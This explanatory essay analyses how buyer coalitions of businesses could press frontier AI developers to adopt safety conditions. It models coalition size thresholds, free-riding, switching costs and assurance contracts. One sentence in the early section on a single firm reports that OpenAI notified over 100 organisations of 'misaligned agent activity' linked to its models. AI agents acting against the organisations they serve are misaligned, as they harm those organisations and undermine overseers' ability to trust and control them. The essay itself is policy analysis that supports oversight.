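# Buyer coalitions and collective purchasing commitments for AI safety

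## What a buyer coalition is and why one buyer has little power

A buyer coalition is a group of purchasers who agree to apply a common condition, target or commitment to what they buy. Companies have formed such groups to buy renewable electricity, raise labour standards in factories, pay for carbon removal and keep their advertising away from harmful content. In artificial intelligence, the members would be businesses and public bodies that attach safety conditions to their purchases. These conditions would cover how an AI developer builds, tests, secures or releases its models. The members would hope to influence frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the largest suppliers of such models to businesses.

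### One firm and its supplier

Large enterprises spend an average of roughly $7 million a year each on language models, according to survey figures collected in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026). The survey comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture investor with a stake in OpenAI. Suppose the managers of a firm that spends this much dislike how their supplier handles risk. They may have read that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations by late September 2026 of "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported. Whether they complain and get a polite reply or cancel and move to a competitor, the supplier does not change how it trains or tests its models.

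One buyer has little power mainly because it supplies so little of the seller's revenue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in autumn 2026 ahead of a planned stock-market listing. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which is equivalent to $7 million in just under an hour. More than 1,900 of its customers had each brought in over $1 million in the preceding twelve months, and about 250 had brought in over $10 million. The firm would therefore be one of Anthropic's bigger customers, but even its whole budget would supply only about one five-thousandth of the year's revenue.

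Anthropic's growth makes the loss of the firm's business even less significant. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion in three months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That increase is about 3,000 times what the firm pays Anthropic in a quarter.

A few buyers are large enough to have influence on their own. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none exceeded 10%, according to the summary of the filing in Sacra's *Anthropic*. A customer that provides 5% of revenue can expect a developer to discuss almost any request seriously. Large buyers in other industries have long used this kind of influence. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules affect their suppliers' labour conditions,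 environmental measures and product quality, and suggests that AI procurement could follow the same pattern. The weakness described in this section therefore applies only to smaller buyers, but one developer's accounts suggest that this group includes nearly all buyers.

Together, however, those ordinary buyers matter a great deal. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing capacity, and it needs rising sales to pay for it. Much of its revenue carries no long-term commitment, so customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Herrera and Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A developer in that position can ignore losing any one $7 million customer, but it could not ignore several hundred of them leaving at once for the same stated reason.

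### What it costs to leave

Leaving a provider takes work and money, even for a buyer with the right to leave at short notice. Costa reports that only 11% of enterprise teams changed model provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already had. These figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. For each additional supplier, a firm has to carry out a security review, read technical documents and negotiate a data-processing agreement. A firm that switches in protest pays for all of this itself, and the others who benefit from its protest contribute nothing.

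However, 81% of very large companies in the Andreessen Horowitz survey were using or testing three or more model families by January 2026. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, also found that many applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, used several models at the same time. A company with three suppliers under contract can move some of its work between them quite easily. But Costa attributes the use of several models to their different strengths, such as coding or handling long documents. If that is right, dropping a supplier altogether means doing some tasks worse, which would explain the low rate of switching.

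A supplier also learns little from a buyer's departure, because usage can fall for many reasons. Sacra relays a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, a legal software company, moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A customer who left over safety testing would look the same in the supplier's revenue figures. Buyers also have few alternatives, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together receive about 88 to 89% of enterprise spending on language models by Costa's count. A buyer who leaves one of them over its safety practices will probably move to another of the three, and may have similar complaints there.

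### Safety work that everyone gets

Even when a buyer is large enough to win a concession, most of the benefit goes to other people. Some contract terms apply only to the customer who negotiates them, such as how long the supplier keeps the customer's data or which country the servers are in. But when a developer tests a model more thoroughly before release, or protects its weights better against theft, every customer benefits.

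Tsoy (2026) modelled this distinction using game theory in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which bear the cost when the model causes an accident. The provider's safety training reduces accidents for all the firms, whereas a firm's extra training on its own data helps only that firm. The provider first decides how much to invest, then bargains over the access fee with each firm separately, and each pair takes the other deals as given. Because the provider recovers only part of the value of its safety work through fees, it may invest less than would be best for the industry's profits or for the market as a whole. Competition, however, generally leads the client firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

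The model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The gap is presumably wider for those risks, because much of the harm would fall on people who are not customers of anyone in the market. Tsoy also assumes that buyers bargain separately, which is realistic but is the part a coalition would change.

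### Free-riding

Forming a coalition does not by itself solve the problem, because the shared benefit gives each firm a reason to let others do the work. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from a joint effort without sharing its cost. Suppose that a safer supplier would be worth $1 million to the firm, and that joining a coalition would cost it $200,000 in legal work, tests of alternative models and staff time. These figures are invented, but the pattern is the same whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The firm's net gain depends on whether it joins and on what other buyers do.

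| | Enough other buyers join | Too few other buyers join |
|---|---|---|
| The firm joins | $800,000 | −$200,000 |
| The firm stays out | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The firm is $200,000 better off outside the coalition in every column of the table. Every other buyer faces a similar table. If they all stay out, no coalition forms and each gets nothing, when each could have had $800,000.

The table omits the case in which the coalition is exactly one member short, so the firm's decision determines whether it succeeds. Joining then brings the firm $800,000, and staying out brings nothing. If *p* is the probability of this case, the expected gain from joining is *p* × $1,000,000 − $200,000, which is positive only when *p* is above one in five. A customer that provides 5% of a developer's revenue might believe its chance is that high, but one that provides 0.02% could hardly believe so.

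Organisers can change these payoffs. An assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too, removes the $200,000 loss in the right-hand column, though a firm that expects the coalition to succeed without it can still gain by staying out. Organisers can also give members something that outsiders do not get. If membership itself were worth $250,000 to the firm, joining would be the better choice in both columns. (Whether a firm ought to join even when it does not pay is a moral question, and no table of payoffs answers it.)

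### Four forms of coalition

Existing coalitions differ most in what their members promise.

Each RE100 member commits to a public target of using only renewable electricity by 2050 at the latest and reports its progress every year, under the joining criteria in Climate Group's *Join RE100 and future-proof your electricity use*. Climate Group, which runs RE100, counts more than 400 members, and together they use more electricity in a year than South Korea.

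Frontier organises a pooled advance purchase of carbon removal, which the industry so far delivers only in small quantities. Members commit money and Frontier's staff arrange the purchases for them, as Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* describes. The buyers named in Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) include Google and Anthropic, which both develop frontier AI.

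Companies that join the Fair Labor Association agree to uphold a shared workplace code throughout their supply chains, according to its *Manufacturing Standards*. Assessors approved by the association check how suppliers apply the code, and the association says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it makes all its reports public.

The fourth form is refusal to buy below a common floor. The usual example is the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an advertisers' group with a "brand safety floor" for content that advertising should not support. How far its members promised to refuse is disputed. The World Federation of Advertisers, or WFA (2024), which ran GARM, called the group's tools voluntary, and Forrester's *The Curtain Falls On GARM* reported that many WFA member brands had kept buying below the floor. The WFA shut GARM down in August 2024, two days after the social network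 X sued the federation.

These promises take very different amounts of effort to keep. An RE100 member commits to changing its own electricity supply and has until 2050 to do it, while a Fair Labor Association member has to get other companies to change their behavior and allow inspections. All four groups also offer their members private benefits. The Climate Group advertises investor confidence and a stronger brand, Frontier provides experts who find and vet projects, the Fair Labor Association accredits companies that meet its standards, and GARM's tools helped brands keep their advertisements away from material that would embarrass them.

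A coalition for AI safety would need some equivalent, and shared security reviews are one candidate. Costa describes a market in which each company repeats the same reviews of the same few developers. A coalition that did each review once and shared the results would save its members money even if no developer changed its conduct.

### Bargaining over price and bargaining over conduct

Many buying groups exist only to get a discount, and their success isn't evidence of whether buyers can win safety conditions. AI developers already bargain over price, even with single customers. Herrera and Kahn described how Anthropic offers lower rates to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. Nolan reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. In August 2025 the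 US government's purchasing agency obtained ChatGPT and Claude for federal agencies at $1 per agency each, and Gemini at $0.47 per agency.

A discount is easy to bargain for because the customer can check it on the invoice, and the seller can grant it to one customer and refuse it to the next. A buying group can therefore keep its gains for its members, which is a good reason to join. Better conduct is harder to bargain for. The developer has to change how it works for everybody, so the concession costs it more than any one contract is worth, and outsiders benefit as much as members do. Buyers will also struggle to verify the change. Members may have to pay more or go without the best model for a while, whereas members of a discount group save money from the first day.

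The aims of safer AI and lower prices can also conflict. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests in safety because it recovers some of the value through access fees. If a group used its combined bargaining power only to push fees down, the provider would keep less of that value and, by the model's logic, have less reason to invest. Buyers who want safer AI may do better to offer a developer something in return, such as a longer contract or a higher price, than to demand both safety and a discount.

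### What a coalition for AI would have to settle

Anyone who proposes a coalition of AI buyers has five questions to answer.

- How large must it be? The answer depends on how much revenue the members control and on what the safety condition would cost the developer. Some developers are out of reach at any size: *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company that does not put selling to businesses first.
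- How firmly does the promise bind? A target for 2050 and a signed purchase contract are both commitments, but a member can drift away from the first for years before anyone notices.
- Who checks the developer, and who checks the members? A buyer of electricity can at least read a meter. A buyer of AI sees the finished model and very little of how the developer trained, tested or secured it.
- How much of the effect leaks away? If other customers take up whatever the coalition gives up, the developer loses nothing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies deal with this by law, making access to their markets conditional on verifiable safety standards and keeping out uncertified AI services at the border. A voluntary group of companies has no border to close.
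- Is it lawful? Competition law exists partly to stop rival firms from agreeing on whom they will deal with and on what terms, and a joint safety condition is an agreement about terms.

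## How large a coalition must be before an AI developer changes its practice

A developer that cares about profit will accept a safety condition if it expects refusing to cost more than complying. If a condition would cost a large developer $500 million a year, a coalition whose members supply about 2% of its revenue would be enough, provided the developer was certain they would leave if it refused. If the developer thought there was a one in two chance of their leaving, the members would need to supply about 4%. Both figures come from a simple model and depend heavily on its assumptions.

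### The developer's choice

Suppose a coalition asks a developer to meet a safety condition, and the members say they will take their business elsewhere if it refuses. Five quantities decide the answer:

- *R* is the developer's annual revenue.
- *m* is its profit margin, meaning the part of each dollar of revenue that it would lose as profit if the customer left.
- *s* is the coalition's share of its revenue.
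- *p* is the chance, in the developer's own estimate, that the members really would leave.
- *C* is the yearly cost of complying, including any sales it loses through delay.

If the developer complies, it keeps every customer and pays for the change, so it earns *mR* − *C*. If it refuses, it loses the coalition's business with probability *p*, and its expected earnings are *mR* − *p·s·m·R*. (Costs that are the same either way drop out.) Complying is at least as profitable when

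*p·s·m·R* ≥ *C*

The left side is the profit the developer expects to lose by refusing. Dividing both sides by *p·m·R* gives the share the coalition needs: *s* ≥ *C* / (*p·m·R*).

The model assumes that the developer doesn't replace the revenue it loses. In practice, other customers would replace some of it, so the coalition would have to be larger to cause the same net loss.

It also assumes that the developer wants only profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. If such a company already sees some value in a safety measure, the coalition only has to cover the rest of the cost. The share the company would cover itself may be small, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness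 to make real sacrifices for safety.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical developer has *R* = $50 billion and *m* = 0.5, and a condition has *C* = $500 million. These numbers are invented, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported a similar annualized revenue for OpenAI. The developer's customers together bring in $25 billion of profit, and $500 million is 2% of that, so the threshold is 2%. If *p* is one half, the threshold doubles to 4%.

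A very large customer that provides 0.1% of the developer's revenue spends $50 million a year. Losing that customer would cost the developer $25 million in profit, or an expected $12.5 million if *p* is one half. The developer saves $500 million by refusing, so it refuses. Twenty such buyers acting together would reach the threshold if the developer were certain they would leave, and forty would reach it if *p* were one half.

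The table gives the threshold for other values of *C* and *p*. The last column assumes that each member spends $7 million a year, the average for large enterprises, and all of it with this developer. Most firms divide their budget among developers, so a real coalition would need more members.

| Yearly cost of the condition | Chance that members leave | Share of revenue needed | Spending needed | Buyers needed at $7 million each |
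|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.5 | 0.16% | $80 million | 12 |
| $500 million | 1 | 2% | $1 billion | 143 |
| $500 million | 0.5 | 4% | $2 billion | 286 |
| $500 million | 0.1 | 20% | $10 billion | 1,429 |
| $2 billion | 0.5 | 16% | $8 billion | 1,143 |

The coalition's members must spend *C* / (*p·m*) regardless of the developer's revenue, so the share of revenue they need to account for falls as the developer grows. If the members' use of AI grows with the market, they may reach the threshold without recruiting anyone, as long as the cost of the condition stays the same.

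### Whether the members would really leave

A developer has good reason to doubt a threat to leave, because few customers switch. Costa reports that 11% do so each year. If the developer used that rate as its estimate of *p*, the coalition in the example would need to account for 18% of the developer's revenue. That figure is probably too high, because the coalition's members have announced an intention to leave and the average customer has not, although members lose nothing by making such an announcement.

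Members who already use several suppliers can threaten more credibly, because they can move work without cancelling anything. Usage-based fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and companies often shift work between Anthropic and OpenAI when a new release changes which model is best for a task. In the formula, *p* can also stand for the share of the members' spending that would move. A developer certain to lose half of that spending has the same expected loss as one with a 50% chance of losing all of it.

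Anthropic's multi-year contracts with a minimum spend weaken a coalition because, as Herrera and Kahn reported, customers cannot cancel them. Anthropic's revenue under contract but not yet earned rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. Until its contract ends, a member can withhold only what it spends above the minimum, so a coalition would be strongest if many members' contracts came up for renewal at about the same time. Some buyers avoid these deals. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, said in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that nobody can bet on a supplier for three or five years when a rival might overtake it.

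To make a credible threat to leave a developer, the members also need another supplier they can switch to. Chinese developers such as Moonshot release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Sacra notes that American companies host one of these models on US servers without keeping customers' data. Such a model is an alternative for buyers worried about price or privacy, but a poor one for a coalition that wants developers to protect their weights from theft, since Moonshot publishes its weights. That coalition's threat is credible only if at least one developer that keeps its weights private is willing to meet the demand, so the coalition may do best to approach several such developers and offer its business to those that accept.

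### How much profit leaves with them

The margin in the formula should deduct only the costs that disappear when a customer leaves, mainly the computing power that serves its requests. The operating margin in a company's accounts is lower because it also deducts salaries, research and other costs that remain after the customer has gone. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about −3%. With that number, the formula would show the company gaining from the loss of customers.

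Published figures put this margin, *m*, anywhere from 0.42 to about 0.85. The high estimate uses Herrera and Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026, which are $2.4 billion for the cost of serving customers and $16.28 billion for revenue. However, their computing costs do not match those that Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, took from the same filing. The low estimate treats all of the third quarter's computing costs, including those for research, as costs of serving customers.

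Losing only a few customers might cost less than either figure implies. Sacra's numbers imply that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose by about $4.3 billion between the second and third quarters while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. That is roughly 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, though some of the computing went to research. Rijo reported that Anthropic had bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year ones. If a small coalition left, the company could let some of that expensive capacity lapse. Setting *m* to 0.2 raises the threshold in the example from 2% to 5%.

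A larger departure of customers would reduce Anthropic's profit more for each dollar of revenue lost. Once Anthropic had given up its short-term computing capacity, it would be left with long contracts that can require payment for capacity it does not use. Nearly all the revenue lost beyond that point would be lost profit, unless the company found another use for the capacity.

Shareholders may also look beyond one year's profit. Sacra puts Anthropic's valuation at $1.5 trillion and its annualised revenue at $80 billion, a ratio of nearly 19 to 1. If investors held to that ratio, losing $1 billion of yearly revenue would take about $19 billion off the company's value. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a sale of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or around $60 billion. Managers trying to raise that much would presumably take a public walkout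 very seriously, but they would also worry about a safety condition that slowed growth.

### One-off costs and delays

Some safety measures require one large payment. A developer deciding whether to spend $500 million once on better security would compare that payment with the profit it would lose if refusing meant losing the members' business for three years. Ignoring interest, the threshold falls from 2% to about 0.7%. A coalition that can promise several years of business therefore needs fewer members to secure this kind of measure.

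A test that holds up every new model is much more expensive, because the developer pays again at each release. Suppose it makes *n* releases a year, the condition delays each by *d* months, and during a delay it loses a fraction *f* of its profit to rivals with newer models. The yearly cost is then *n·d·f·m·R* / 12, and putting this into the formula gives

*s* ≥ *n·d·f* / (12*p*)

With four releases a year, a delay of one month each and a loss of 10%, the coalition must account for 3.3% of the developer's revenue if *p* is 1 and 6.7% if *p* is one half. The developer's total revenue and margin cancel out of the calculation. Market growth would help the coalition if the cost of a delay were fixed, but it does not help here because that cost grows in proportion to the developer's revenue.

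The true value of *f* may well be higher than 10%. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credited new models, lower prices and AI agents. In the same period, Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz thought one reason was that users disliked several of Anthropic's recent models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Nobody has separated the effect of the models from that of the price cuts, but a developer seeing these numbers would be reluctant to delay a release by even a month.

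A developer loses less from a delay if its rivals accept it too, since customers then have no newer model to move to. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. A coalition that asked all the leading developers for the same waiting period would be asking each to give up less than if it approached one alone.

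A coalition above the threshold may still fail if the developer has other strong reasons to refuse. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policies or commercial terms supplied that share of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also said tighter enforcement could affect its growth. The share, worth roughly $2 billion, is larger than the coalition in the example would control. Anthropic may not have given up all of that revenue, but it is evidently prepared to put some at risk.

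### Conditions that a developer can meet for some customers only

Besides complying or refusing, a developer can respond to some conditions by selling a compliant version to the coalition and changing nothing for its other customers. These divisible conditions include those on how long the developer keeps a customer's data, which filters it puts on a model's answers and how detailed its logs are.

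Other conditions, such as better protection of model weights, are indivisible, because the developer can only meet them for all its customers at once. If a coalition that makes up 4% of customers wants tests before training continues, the developer can only stop the training run for everyone or let it go on. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, use the same underlying model, but Mythos has different safeguards and is available only through trusted programmes. The company can vary the safeguards between customers, but both groups depend on the same training and testing.

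Size matters much less for divisible conditions. Suppose that compliance costs the developer *c* for each dollar of revenue from the members who want it. The total cost is *c·s·R*, and the developer gains by complying when *p·m* ≥ *c*, which does not depend on the coalition's share, *s*. If *m* and *p* are both 0.5, the developer should be willing to spend up to 25 cents per dollar of a customer's business, even if that customer acts alone. Most divisible conditions also have some set-up cost, which favours larger buyers, but it can be modest. If a special version cost $20 million in total, the buyer with 0.1% of revenue could get it alone, provided the developer was convinced that the buyer would otherwise leave.

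A recent example is Anthropic's change to its data retention rules. The company had been retaining what customers typed into Fable because it worried that people might use the model for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz listed this retention among the likely reasons for the company's slower third quarter. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* described a new arrangement in which automated monitoring runs on the customer's own cloud. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that by late November enterprise customers could keep their prompts and the model's responses on their own servers. These accounts do not establish that lost sales caused the change. If lost sales did cause it, customers changed Anthropic's practice without a coalition, and the change loosened a safeguard against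 misuse.

A developer may try to meet a condition intended to cover all its customers by applying it only to coalition members. Suppose the coalition asks for sixty days of outside testing before a new model goes on sale. The developer could withhold the model from members for sixty days and sell it to everyone else at once. The members would have a tested product, but the risk to the public would be the same as before. The condition therefore has to apply to all customers, for example by requiring that none of them receive the model until the tests are finished.

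### Who buys frontier AI in late 2026

Chinese developers compete with the three market leaders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mainly on price and open weights. Many widely quoted figures on which models companies use come from surveys by Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026, according to data from Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software. Ramp's count is independent of Menlo but doesn't measure how much each customer spends. Anthropic's stock-market filings are a better basis for estimating *s* because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. The 2026 figures are unaudited, however.

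Two customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). No customer supplied that large a share in 2026, and Anthropic's dependence on its largest customers was still falling in the third quarter, when customers outside the top five supplied 79% of revenue.

A coalition could find plenty of spending among customers below the top five. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. They averaged about $2.2 million and together supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of total revenue. To impose the $500 million condition from the worked example on Anthropic, with the same margin, a coalition would need members who together spend $1 billion a year. That is about 460 average customers from this group, or 100 of the roughly 250 that spend at least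 $10 million. If each member had only a 50% chance of leaving, both numbers would double. The remaining 26% of revenue came from about 40 million small customers, whom nobody could realistically organise one by one.

The top five customers each account for about 5% of revenue on average, or over $2 billion a year, so an average member of the group could pass either threshold alone. The filing does not name these customers, but VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins* described Anthropic's earlier dependence on coding tools, including GitHub Copilot. A company that sells a coding tool needs the newest model as soon as its competitors have it, so it probably would not want to demand a slower release, even though it has the power to.

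Much less is public about the other two leaders. OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027 and has not had to publish comparable figures. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that business customers now bring in more than half of its revenue (吕, 2026, *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*). The rest comes largely from consumers, whom a coalition of companies would not represent. Google sells advertising, cloud services and other products alongside its Gemini models, so even a large group of AI buyers would account for only a small part of its total revenue.

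### Cloud companies in the middle

Amazon and Google, the cloud companies that resell Claude, handled 48% of Anthropic's sales between January and September 2026. A business that buys Claude through one of them may have no direct contract with Anthropic to renegotiate. If it switches to another model on the same cloud, the cloud company keeps the customer.

These intermediaries have mixed interests. Google holds a stake in Anthropic, supplies it with computing under a commitment of about $121 billion, resells Claude and competes with it through Gemini. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but it offers Claude on its cloud platform and owns GitHub Copilot, which has used Claude. Either could probably press Anthropic to accept a safety condition more effectively than several hundred ordinary customers could. But an investor profits when Anthropic grows quickly, and a rival might use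 a safety condition to hold it back. The partners also cannot impose the condition by shareholder vote, because the shares Anthropic has issued mainly to "strategic business partners" generally carry no votes.

A coalition of ordinary buyers therefore has to decide whether to admit the cloud companies. Admitting one might bring the coalition to the threshold immediately, but outsiders would reasonably ask whose interests the condition served. If the coalition excludes them, it should at least ask members to count what they spend on Claude through a cloud company as well as what they pay Anthropic directly.

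### What economists have found about large buyers

The best-known account of buyer power is *American Capitalism* (1952), by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith. He argued that where a few large sellers dominate a market, large buyers tend to emerge and limit their power, an effect he called countervailing power. One of his examples was the retailer Sears, Roebuck, which in the 1930s bought tyres from Goodyear at 29 to 40% below the going price.

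Galbraith also thought that countervailing power fails when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with customers waiting has little need to bargain. Anthropic was close to this position in 2026. It said it had at times wanted more computing capacity than the cloud companies would supply. OpenAI may have been easier to influence by the end of the year, because its annualised revenue had not grown for two months and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

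Later economists asked why a buyer's size should help it get lower prices. Christopher Snyder's *A Dynamic Theory of Countervailing Power* (1996) considers several suppliers that keep prices high by tacit understanding. A very large order tempts each supplier to undercut the others, so they have to offer big buyers a lower price to remove the temptation. In this model, a large buyer gains because suppliers compete for it, so its size would gain it nothing from a monopolist.

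Size can even weaken buyers' bargaining position. In *The Role of Firm Size in Bilateral Bargaining* (1999), Tasneem Chipty and Snyder studied negotiations between American cable television operators and their programme suppliers. Two buyers gain from merging if losing both would hurt the supplier more than twice as much as losing one. Their estimates suggested the opposite for cable, so merging would have weakened the operators' position. Buyers seem more likely to gain from combining against an AI developer, at least when losing a few customers only lets the developer give up expensive short-term computing, while losing many leaves it with unused capacity under long-term contracts.

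In *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals* (2010), Sara Fisher Ellison and Snyder compared what different American buyers paid for antibiotics in the 1990s. Large drugstore chains paid at most about 2% less than independent shops, and only for drugs that had substitutes. Hospitals and health insurance plans paid much less. They kept restricted lists of the drugs their doctors should prescribe, so they could move patients from one manufacturer's product to another's, whereas a drugstore had to stock whatever the doctor prescribed.

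All this research concerns prices, so it isn't direct evidence that buyers would win an indivisible safety condition. But the difference between hospitals and drugstores probably applies to *p* too. A company that lets each engineering team choose its own model is like a drugstore, and a developer can expect most of those teams to stay. The developer has to take the threat to leave more seriously if head office can remove a model from a short list of approved ones.

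## Pledges that bind only if enough others join

An assurance contract protects buyers from paying for a coalition that fails to form. If a pledge needs ten signatures by a set date and only nine companies sign, nobody owes anything. Crowdfunding sites use the same rule when they refund backers of a campaign that misses its target.

### A game with twenty buyers

Suppose twenty buyers would each gain 5 if a developer adopted a safety condition, and the developer will adopt it if ten of them sign a pledge. Signing costs each signer 2, perhaps because it has to test other models and wait longer for new ones. (One unit could be $100,000.) All twenty decide at the same time. The table gives one buyer's net gain.

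| How many of the other 19 sign | It signs an ordinary pledge | It signs an assurance contract | It does not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 or more | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The assurance contract changes only one payoff. A buyer who signs gets 0 instead of −2 if the coalition fails, so no buyer loses anything when that happens.

That does not guarantee success. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no buyer could do better by changing only its own decision. Failure is stable when eight or fewer buyers have signed, because nobody gains by adding a signature that still leaves the total short of ten. If signing takes even a little legal work, the few who have signed would do better to withdraw, so the only stable failure is the one in which nobody signs.

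Having exactly ten signers is also stable. A signer who withdrew would void the pledge and lose 3, while an outsider who joined would gain 3 instead of 5. With eleven or more signers, each would do better to leave. The contract does not determine which of the 184,756 possible groups of ten forms, and every buyer would rather be outside it.

If the buyers cannot agree on who should sign, they may all wait. Suppose each signs with the same probability. The only probabilities at which no buyer wants to change its behaviour are zero and about 42%. At 42%, a buyer's expected gain from signing (3 times the chance that its signature is the decisive tenth) equals its expected saving from staying out (2 times the chance that at least ten others sign). The pledge then reaches ten signatures only 31% of the time.

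Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reached a more hopeful result for people who can choose how much to give. In their example, neighbours each offer money towards a streetlight. A collector buys it if the offers cover the cost and otherwise returns the money. When the offers equal the cost, anyone who offers a dollar less loses the light. The neighbours could still all offer nothing, but Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out by assuming that each allows for small mistakes by the others. Since a failed offer costs nothing, even a slight chance of success makes it worth offering something. In every equilibrium that remains, the neighbours get the light whenever it is worth its cost.

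Buyers could copy this scheme by offering different sums towards a developer's cost of complying. However, Bagnoli and Lipman assume that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which they call a very strong assumption. It is even stronger for companies, which rarely know how much their competitors would pay for a safer supplier.

### A bonus when the pledge fails

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, proposed paying the signers of a pledge if it fails. Suppose an organiser promises each signer 1 if fewer than ten sign. A buyer who expects failure now has a reason to sign, because it would get 1 instead of 0, or 3 if its signature is the tenth, so failure is no longer a stable outcome. If exactly ten sign, the organiser pays no bonus.

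The bonus doesn't reduce the outsiders' advantage. Once ten others have signed, a buyer still gets 5 by staying out and 3 by signing. Tabarrok proves more generally that whenever the threshold is lower than the number of people invited, exactly enough sign to meet it and the rest free-ride.

A bonus also helps buyers who can't agree on who should sign. In the version where every buyer is equally likely to sign, a bonus of 1 raises that likelihood from 42% to 49% and the pledge's chance of success from 31% to 54%. The organiser would pay out about 3.6 per attempt on average, but needs 9 in reserve ($900,000 at $100,000 a unit) in case nine buyers sign.

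Tabarrok deals with free-riding by requiring everyone to sign. In a group of twenty, a buyer who signs gets 3 if all the others sign and 1 otherwise, while a buyer who refuses always gets 0. Signing is therefore the best choice whatever the others do, which is why the contract is called "dominant". But a single refusal blocks the pledge, and some buyers may not value the condition enough to pay for it. Tabarrok also modelled buyers whose values are private and equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a maximum. In a large group of such buyers, the organiser's most profitable threshold is about half the group, and the pledge succeeds only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* gives a pessimistic assessment of raising large sums this way, because organisers can seldom identify many people who value the good above a known minimum.

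Free-riding also disappears if only signers can enjoy the result. Tabarrok shows that signing is then a dominant strategy at any threshold. A coalition cannot restrict the benefits of a safer model to its members, but members-only services such as shared security reviews would have the same effect if each member valued them at more than the 2 it pays to sign.

### Laboratory tests

Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, ran the first laboratory test of these bonuses and found that people responded much as the theory predicts, though with systematic deviations. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, ran an experiment closer to a real campaign. Groups of ten students had two minutes to fund a project that cost 300 experimental dollars. If they succeeded, each student received between 20 and 100 experimental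 dollars, whether or not they had contributed. Everyone could see contributions as they arrived and add more at any time. If a project failed, some offered only a refund, and others added a bonus of 20% of what each person had pledged.

| What contributors received if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund and 20% bonus | 60.5% | 29 |
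| Refund and 20% bonus on first-minute pledges only | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses did better than the plain refund, but the difference between the two bonuses could be due to chance. Groups offered the early bonus had pledged an average of 234 dollars by the halfway point, compared with about 165 under the other rules. When the bonus was available for the full two minutes, many people waited until the last few seconds, and some groups just missed the target. Without any bonus, a slow start usually led to failure. An organiser of buyers could therefore reserve the bonus for companies that sign in the first few months.

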